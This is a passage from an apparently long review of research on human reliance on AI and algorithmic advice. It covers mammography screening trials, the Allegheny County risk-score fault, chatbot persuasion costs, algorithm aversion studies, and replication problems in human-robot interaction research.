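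Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36, so the label may have led them to overlook about 16. The evidence is weak because the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though another radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them. Even so, the benefit of the alerts appears to have been much larger than the harm from the label.

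### Reading in the laboratory and in the clinic

Radiologists may also read differently in an experiment, whether or not AI is involved. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms that included some they had already read in the clinic, then compared the new recommendations with the original clinical decisions on the same images. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there.

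Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a closer match. Ten experts each reread 200 examinations they had reported in the previous five years. Agreement between the two readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 to 0.73 depending on the conditions, not far below the 0.77 for other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions. Agreement was lowest when the readers couldn't see the patient's earlier mammograms. Soh and colleagues point out that in earlier research, readers in the clinic sometimes had information that was missing from the test, such as extra images or computer-aided detection. Some of the "laboratory" effect may therefore come from missing information rather than a change in behaviour.

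The readers in Soh and colleagues' study tended to detect more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference was not significant. The selection of cases probably contributed to this. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity was about 50 percent by design. A reader who looks again at images they misread will usually get some of them right.

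The direction of the difference between laboratory and clinical performance also varies between studies. Gur and colleagues' readers did better in the clinic, but radiologists in the next study missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so there is no basis for correcting every laboratory result up or down by a fixed amount.

### Why people miss what is rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these cases over nine months, so only about 1 percent of all examinations showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

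The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings differed in how common cancer was, and the laboratory readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should have tried harder in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

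Simpler experiments support their explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a study in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. When people seldom find a target, they seem to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report one.

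Something similar probably happens when people check an AI's advice and seldom find a mistake. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. Spending less time on the labelled examinations may have been sensible, because they were presumably easier, but it gave the radiologists less chance to notice a mistake.

The mammogram studies varied the frequency of cancer rather than of AI errors, so applying them to AI advice is partly an analogy. The most relevant result Kunar cites is that wrong cues from detection software did more harm when targets were rare. If rare AI errors are also harder to notice, h in the formula rises as q falls, and a scripted study with many errors will underestimate overreliance on an accurate system.

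Even if users accept a larger share of wrong advice in deployment, they may accept fewer errors in total if the deployed system is more accurate. If participants accept half of the wrong advice in an experiment, that share can at most double in deployment. A deployed system that is wrong less than half as often as the simulated one would therefore still lead to fewer accepted errors, if the errors are otherwise similar.

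A test with many cancers can also make a system look too good, as happened with older detection software. Manufacturers and researchers usually tested it on sets of images with far more cancers than a clinic sees. According to Kunar, the software then brought little benefit in practice, and the unrealistic tests were part of the problem. Radiologists in those tests may have examined the images more thoroughly than they would have at work.

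One laboratory finding fits how hospitals now use AI. In Kunar's experiments, students looked for cancers that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms, with boxes marking suspicious areas. The students missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the boxes than when both appeared together, and raised no more false alarms. The AI's marks in the Swedish field study and its alerts in the German one also appeared after the radiologist's own reading. Neither field study tested the alternative, so they can't confirm that the order caused the good results.

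### Call workers who saw wrong risk scores

Researchers can rarely plant errors in a live public service, but a software fault once introduced some by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a statistical model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would later be removed from home, the case was marked for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

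For some time, the software wrongly read some of these records as zero. The researchers recalculated the scores from later data and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those marked as mandatory by mistake. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that the software had scored too low, compared with about 30 percent of the rest.

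Before the tool arrived, the workers investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, so the tool mainly changed which families they chose to investigate.

Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any scores were wrong, because they may have relied on the caller's account and the family's records, which would have led them towards the corrected score. The 57 percent includes some families that workers would have investigated anyway, so it doesn't measure overreliance. To calculate how many, the researchers would have needed to know how workers treated similar cases before the tool arrived, but they couldn't reproduce the fault for that earlier period.

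"Wrong" here also means that a score differed from the recalculated score, not that it was checked against what happened to the child. Some scores changed because the county later learned more about a family, for example that a different adult was responsible. If investigations produced some of that information, a case could have a higher corrected score because a worker had decided to investigate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes mattered less than the fault. The outcomes of the investigations provide some reassurance, because among investigated cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose risk had been underestimated, but to only 15 percent of the others.

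The workers had several advantages over most participants in scripted studies:

- They heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced scores.
- They had to justify closing a mandatory case to a supervisor, and their decisions affected real children.

Access to other evidence is probably the most important of these, because without it even a suspicious worker couldn't tell which scores to doubt. But it isn't enough by itself, since participants in the 2021 food experiment could see the whole meal and still followed much of the wrong advice. The effect of accountability is harder to assess here. The supervisor's approval made it harder to reject a wrong high score, which should have increased overreliance, but responsibility for real families may have made workers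 more careful.

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after a tool is introduced would do as well, since they would never have learned to decide without it. If they would not, the results from 2016 and 2017 could become too optimistic as experienced staff leave. Researchers could test this by training one group of new workers with the tool and another without it, then giving both groups the same scripted wrong scores. They could vary access to records in the same way. Such an experiment would separate causes that always occurred together in Allegheny County.

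### From paid attention to voluntary exposure

Persuasion experiments pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside the experiment, a campaign first has to get their attention. The effect on a whole population is roughly

population effect = share exposed × effect on those exposed

and most experiments measure only the last term. The difference between text and conversation also belongs to that term.

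In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate both terms. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, of which about 5 points remained about a month later. A second experiment compared a newer model with ordinary campaign advertisements on three issues and found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

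The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's social media platforms. They spent $199.74 on advertising and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. With the cost of running the model included, each conversation cost $3.68. When they offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9 percent) sent at least two messages. If those 73 had responded as survey participants did, the lasting effect averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement would have been 0.009 × 5 percentage points, or about 0.04. Applying the survey result to the whole audience would have overestimated the effect more than a hundredfold.

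Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how the campaign recruits people, and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect in real life, but that the advertisements would keep only 1 percent of theirs. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 percent, but they used the lowest, 1 percent, because campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The table recalculates the costs with other assumptions, using the unpaid conversations on Meta.

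| Share of the survey effect that remains | Cost per voter, video advertisement | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $526 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $7,360 |

Applying the same discount to both probably underestimates the chatbot's effect, because people who type replies are paying at least some attention, while people forced to watch an advertisement may look away. But even with no discount for the chatbot, the experts' median estimate makes advertisements about ten times cheaper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and they noticed that survey participants engaged more with it than people recruited through Meta did. Their finding that exposure is difficult to buy is based on measured responses, but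 the ranking of costs depends mostly on the choice of discount.

A company or government that influenced a popular assistant wouldn't need advertising to recruit users, because many people already use chatbots for other purposes. Repeated contact could also affect people differently from a single conversation. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues found little effect on political views, which suggests that access to users doesn't guarantee influence.

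People may also leave advice unused. When Kunar's students could choose whether to see the software's boxes, they asked for them in only 34 percent of trials. An experiment that shows everyone the advice measures its effect on people who see it, but a hospital or employer also needs to know how many people will look at it.

### What field data leave out

Overreliance is hard to measure in the field because researchers rarely know which outputs were wrong. In the German study, the AI's alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. Some of the 1,156 rejections were presumably correct, while others may have left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more only after two or three years of follow-up. Researchers running a scripted study can score the same decision immediately because they wrote the AI's output and know whether it is wrong.

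The Swedish trial ran the AI only on the AI group's images. If researchers now ran the same version on the control group's stored images, they could use follow-up data to identify the cancers it would have missed and calculate the share that radiologists found without it. Comparing that share with the share of AI-missed cancers that radiologists found in the AI group would give an estimate of h from real practice.

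Good comparison groups are rare outside randomised trials. In the German study, some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This left fewer suspicious cases in the AI group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8 percent. The difference rose to 17.6 percent after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' choices. Their checks support the adjustment, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Random assignment avoids this problem, though even in the Swedish trial the software failed to analyse the images of 342 women in the AI group. The researchers rightly kept these women in the group, since such failures are part of using a real system.

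The system may also change during a study. The German product went through ten updates, including three to its AI models, so the result is an average over several versions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on past British examinations and then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system flagged an image as suspicious. The Swedish researchers named a single version of their software, which makes their result easier to interpret, but the last women joined the trial in December 2022 and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A hospital buying the current version has to decide whether results for the older one still apply.

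## Replications and pooled analyses

Researchers who study how people respond to AI can repeat an experiment in three ways. They can run it again with the same script, model or robot to check whether the first result was a fluke. They can write a new script or use a different robot to check whether the result depended on details of the first one. Or they can replace the simulated system with a working one, which is the only one of the three that tests whether a finding transfers to real models. The comparisons of wizards with automatic tutors, and of Cheng and colleagues' vignettes with live chat, made this replacement, but other things changed at the same time.

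A successful replication that uses the same script can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example, 1,000 people saw five scripted errors. A second team that showed the same errors to another 1,000 people would probably get a figure within 3 points of the first, even if both figures were 9 points too high for scripted errors in general.

### After people see an algorithm err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's forecasts or advice to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used real statistical models rather than invented output. In the first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some practised on 15 students and saw how accurate their own forecasts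 were, others saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, and others saw both. A control group skipped the practice.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus. The bonus was a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and people's own forecasts $1.38. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

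People also lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that was not significant.

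Dietvorst and colleagues then changed the task, asking 410 people recruited online to rank American states by their number of airline passengers (Study 3a). Study 3b repeated this with 1,036 people because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. In one important comparison, among people who had seen the model beat them, the reluctance to choose it was significant in Study 3b (p = 0.002) but not in Study 3a (p = 0.111).

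The published test statistics also allow a comparison of sizes. For a choice between two options, the strength of an effect is

φ = √(χ²/N)

where χ² is the test statistic and N is the number of people compared. It runs from 0, for no association, to 1. The table compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's.

| Study | Task and choice | People compared | φ |
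|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' success; own forecasts or the model's | 271 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Students' success; another person's forecasts or the model's | 264 | 0.23 |
| 3a | Airline passengers; own forecasts or the model's | 309 | 0.12 |
| 3b | Exact repeat of 3a | 783 | 0.15 |

The exact replication found almost the same effect size as the original study. The effect was more than twice as large with the students, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but the task, the payment and the source of participants had all changed, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. The direction of the effect was the same every time. Using 0.38 as the general strength of algorithm aversion would have been badly wrong about airline passengers, even though both studies used real models and real money.

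### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

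weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average score was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would score 0.45 (9/20) with a second guess of 152, and 0.30 with a second guess of 149. People showed similar preferences when they predicted the popularity of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. The 199 other researchers who were asked to predict the result on attraction expected people to favour the human advice.

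The two findings are compatible. People in the weight experiment had no chance to see the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups also chose the model more often than the human. Later papers still cite the 2015 studies as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Most people give too little weight to anyone's advice, so a person who keeps her own forecast may be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

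Researchers disagree on what counts as algorithm aversion. According to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, some use the term only when people can see that the algorithm is the best option, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that may be better. Researchers could therefore observe the same behaviour in two experiments and reach opposite conclusions about whether it shows aversion.

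Participants may also have had different ideas of what an algorithm was. In the weight experiment, it was an average of earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to people or to an algorithm. They sometimes explained that the algorithm used other people's estimates, and sometimes said only that an algorithm had produced the number. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that their model was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts. Neither group described a chatbot, so neither result is direct evidence about language models. But participants who read "an algorithm" today may well picture a chatbot, which could change the result of an exact replication.

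### Accuracy and real consequences

People can hardly judge whether to prefer an algorithm without knowing how accurate it is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, discuss a set of experiments in which patients seemed to resist medical AI. "Non-compensatory" means that no advantage in accuracy could make up for the adviser being a machine. Some of the experiments could not test this, because the AI and the human were equally accurate or participants saw too few of the possible combinations. In three others, patients preferred the AI when it was more accurate than the human. Pezzo and Beckstead knew of more than 25 articles citing the research, none of which mentioned that the resistance appeared only when the human and the AI were equally accurate.

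One suggestion is that people who receive no accuracy figures assume the computer is worse. If so, a scripted study that leaves the figures out partly measures what people believed about computers at the time. People's assumptions about language models have probably changed a great deal since 2020, and a repeat with the same script could fail to reproduce the result for that reason alone.

Another proposed explanation is that people answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) describes a working paper by Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund, who argue that people are less averse to algorithms in real judgements than in hypothetical ones. If so, vignettes would overestimate how much people resist a deployed system. But this can't explain the disagreement between the two best-known sets of studies, because both offered rewards. Dietvorst and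 colleagues paid people according to the forecasts they chose, and accurate guesses in the weight experiment earned a place in a prize draw.

Not all vignettes produce aversion to algorithms. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked 211 people to imagine investing a tenth of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert, both described in equal detail. Each offered a return of 3 or 21 percent and either did or did not leave the final decision to the investor, which made 16 combinations. The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The 95 percent interval, about 3.4 to 4.1, is consistent with either no preference or a mild preference for the expert.

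Three experiments by Schaap and colleagues, with 841 people in total, showed little sign of a default aversion to algorithms. Participants cared about the benefits offered and about keeping control. But the average preference of 3.75 also reflects a design in which algorithms and experts offered high returns equally often. If real investment algorithms usually offer better returns and less control, the average preference in the market could be above or below the midpoint.

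Evidence on how people judge errors is less settled than the original studies suggest. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler tested whether harsher judgements of algorithms' errors depend on what is conventional for the decision, and again found harsher judgements across two studies with 1,199 people. In *Beyond Mere Algorithm Aversion* (2024), people rated descriptions that supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the first study, of 67 people, the AI label lowered ratings of ambiguous descriptions but raised ratings of clear ones. In the second, of 252, ratings during the task did not differ by source, but questionnaires afterwards suggested that opinions about AI vary more than opinions about people. If they do, small studies will more often find a large difference by chance, in either direction.

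People abandoned the algorithm when Dietvorst and colleagues showed them the right answer after every practice forecast, so that nobody could miss its errors. This condition is probably the most useful part of the evidence for a deployed language model, because many chatbot users get no such feedback. A scripted study that provides it would overestimate how quickly they lose confidence.

### Replications with robots

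Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) have repeated few of their own studies. The best-documented case is Ullman, Aladia and Malle (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Replication Science in HRI*. According to *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of replication problems in the field, they had come to doubt one of their earlier findings about trust in robots, which was based on 42 people. They tried again with a different robot and 140 people, with the original robot and 200 people, and online with 396 people. Most of the original results did not appear in any of the three attempts, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

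The original sample was too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference. If the comparison was between two equal groups, 42 people gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. With 200 people, a difference of 0.4 can be detected with the same probability. Because Ullman and colleagues used the same robot again, they could rule out a change of machine as the reason for the failure to replicate. If they had tested only the new robot, they might have concluded that trust depends on the type of robot.

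In *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether a robot's presence affects how well people perform a task. Psychologists have long reported that a human observer affects performance, an effect called social facilitation, so the researchers first tried to reproduce it with a person in the room.

In the first attempt, 45 people matched coloured shapes on a tablet and answered questions about a story, either alone or with a human observer. None of the measures differed significantly with and without the observer. In the second, 31 people did mental arithmetic for 20 pence per correct answer, and a supposed software fault showed them each answer in advance. The researchers inferred cheating from how long people left the answer on screen and how fast they then replied. By this measure, people cheated in 24 percent of rounds with an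 observer and 22 percent without. Because the researchers found no effect of a human observer to use as a comparison, they did not go on to test robots.

These attempts don't rule out social facilitation. According to one review that Irfan and colleagues cite, the average effect is below 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes nearly 400 people in each group. But if the team had tested only robots, they could easily have taken the same lack of effect as proof that people don't treat robots as social beings.

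Irfan and colleagues found that in the arithmetic experiment, people who were alone felt more observed (2.69 out of 5) than people with an observer (1.75). They suggest that taking part in a study is enough to make people feel watched. In laboratory studies of AI, this would affect sessions with simulated and live systems equally, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

In one successful replication, Bejarano and Williams (2024) examined how people assign trust when several robots work as one system, where it may be unclear whether to trust a particular robot or something the robots share. Their online study of 189 people controlled for the robots' apparent gender, which might have influenced the earlier results, and confirmed the key findings. This supports a theory about how people think about robots, but the theory concerns the direction of an effect, so the result is weaker evidence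 of how much anyone would trust a particular robot at work.

### A simulated robot and a physical one

Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, came closest to testing transfer directly. They randomly assigned 29 people to assemble blocks either with a robot arm in a laboratory or with a simulation of the same arm in a web browser. Both groups had the same task and instructions. Dragging a block with a mouse is quicker than lifting one, so the researchers kept the pace similar by using a traffic light in both settings to signal when people could pick up the next block.

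The researchers recorded each person's sequence of moves as a string of letters and grouped similar strings. They found the same strategies in both settings. In the second task, 13 people in each setting built the structure layer by layer, and only three people in the whole study did anything else. Ratings of safety, workload and blocked views did not differ significantly between the settings. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that simulation is a valid way to observe such decisions.

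The first task gives less reason for confidence. Seven of 13 people in the laboratory (54 percent) built the front part first, compared with 4 of 16 (25 percent) in the simulation. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +63 percentage points, so the data fit both identical behaviour and a very large difference. The researchers explain that they did not run an equivalence test on the ratings because they knew of no sound way to choose a margin. Their evidence shows that the same strategies exist in both settings, but not that people choose them equally often.

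The physical robot was also partly simulated. An experimenter entered each participant's moves by hand to avoid object-recognition failures. This and the traffic light made the laboratory more like the simulation than a factory would be. A robot that had to recognise the blocks itself would have made some mistakes, and people might have changed their strategy to work around them.

The table also includes three attempts that *Crisis Ahead?* describes. One concerned the joint Simon effect, a change in reaction times when people share a task with a partner.

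| Finding repeated | What changed | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a model after seeing it err | Only the sample size and some questions | 1,036 | Held |
| Trust in a robot | Only the sample size | 200 | Mostly failed |
| Trust in a robot | Different robot | 140 | Mostly failed |
| Trust in a robot | Moved online | 396 | Mostly failed |
| Trust in a group of robots | Control for the robots' gender | 189 | Key findings held |
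| Giving socially desirable answers to a computer | Robot instead of computer | 107 | No significant effect |
| Joint Simon effect with a robot | Three laboratories in three countries | 170 | One hypothesis held; data loss prevented a full test of the other |
| An earlier study with a physical robot | Virtual-reality robot | 38 | Failed |
| Assembly strategies | Physical robot against browser simulation | 29 | Same strategies; frequencies uncertain |

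Two of these nine replications kept the original system, five changed the robot, the setting or the materials, and two compared a physical robot with a virtual one. None replaced a script with a live language model. The share that failed can't be taken as the failure rate for the field, because researchers are more likely to repeat a study they already doubt.

Some findings may stop replicating because people change. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that many participants in past experiments knew robots only from films. As robots become common, later participants may react differently to the same machine. A live system tested today and a simulated one tested ten years ago therefore differ in their users as well as their output, which is another reason to test both at the same time.

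### What pooling can correct

A pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. *Crisis Ahead?* reviewed nine meta-analyses of how people interact with robots, covering subjects such as trust, personal space and robots' resemblance to humans. The pooled studies were typically small, with a median sample of 29 people in research on children's trust in robots, 37 on personal space and 22 on robots at work. Most effects were small to moderate and varied widely between studies.

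Small samples make published effects look too large. Suppose the true effect is 0.43 standard deviations, about the average effect in a century of social psychology research. A study comparing two groups with 29 people in total would have about a 20 percent chance of a significant result. To be significant, the measured difference would have to be at least 0.76 standard deviations, almost 1.8 times the true one. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published studies will exaggerate the effect, and so will an average of them.

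When researchers test transfer by repeating an old study with a live model, a difference in sample size alone can make the effect seem smaller. For example, the published effect with a script might be 0.8 and a large new study with a live model might find 0.43, with the whole difference due to sample size. The new study needs its own scripted group before the researchers can attribute the difference to the live model.

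Pooling studies can't remove a fault that most of them share. Irfan and colleagues give an example from a 1983 meta-analysis of 241 studies of social facilitation, which compare people who are observed with people who are alone. Only 100 of the studies stated that the experimenter was in another room when the participant was supposed to be alone, and in 96 the experimenter was known to be in the same room. Averaging such studies gives a precise estimate of something other than the difference between being observed and being alone. Studies of overreliance could have the same problem if many of them copy one convenient error rate, such as 25 percent.

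As a rough check for missing studies, the 1983 analysis also calculated how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to make a pooled result non-significant. A common rule treats a result as safe if that number is above 5k + 10, where k is the number of published results. For the finding that observers slow people down on complex tasks, k was 54, so the limit was 280, but the calculated number was only 160. Unpublished studies with no effect could therefore account for the finding.

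A meta-analysis can record whether each study used a simulated or a live system and compare the two averages. This comparison would be useful, but not randomised. If the simulated systems mostly advised crowd workers and were wrong a quarter of the time, while the live ones mostly advised professionals and were rarely wrong, the gap between the averages would reflect all of these differences. Pooling studies that each randomly assigned people to a script or a live model would be better.

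This would also solve much of the sample-size problem. Sixteen laboratories could each recruit 400 of the 6,400 participants needed in the earlier example to show that explanations have a larger effect with a script than with a live model. If each laboratory wrote its own script, the result would not depend on one set of errors. Robot researchers have begun to organise something similar. IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024) announced a workshop to build a community for such projects and noted that nobody yet knows how large the field's replication problem is. A later workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, listed what was still missing, including a choice of studies worth repeating and reasons for the original researchers to cooperate.

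### Missing data and materials

Researchers often can't repeat a study because they can't get its data and materials. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of experimental papers in search of ideas for financial decisions. Fewer than 10 percent had their data in an open repository. Collins also emailed many researchers to ask for their data and materials. About 20 percent, typically people in economics, management and business schools, sent them within a day. Most of the others never replied.

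These figures are one reader's experience, not a systematic count, and some researchers may have ignored a short message from a stranger. But the pattern is believable because, under the publishing rules Collins quotes, the field's main conferences encourage authors to supply data and materials but don't require it. Robot papers also often leave out details for lack of space, and Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues propose a standard appendix for these details in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*.

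Scripted studies should be the easiest to share. The X-ray experiment's 20 images, 20 pieces of advice and answer key could fit in one folder. Another team could rerun the script, write new errors for the same images, or ask a live model about the images and show people its answers. A study with a live model is harder to share because the company may withdraw the model, leaving only the transcripts.

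Collins doubts that the field will have a replication crisis like psychology's, because many experiments depend on software that is too expensive for anyone else to rebuild. Collins expects product designers to try out ideas from the research and drop those that fail. This may protect users from some bad designs, but it does much less to correct the research literature, because a company that tests a published idea on its own customers and finds no benefit has little reason to tell anyone.
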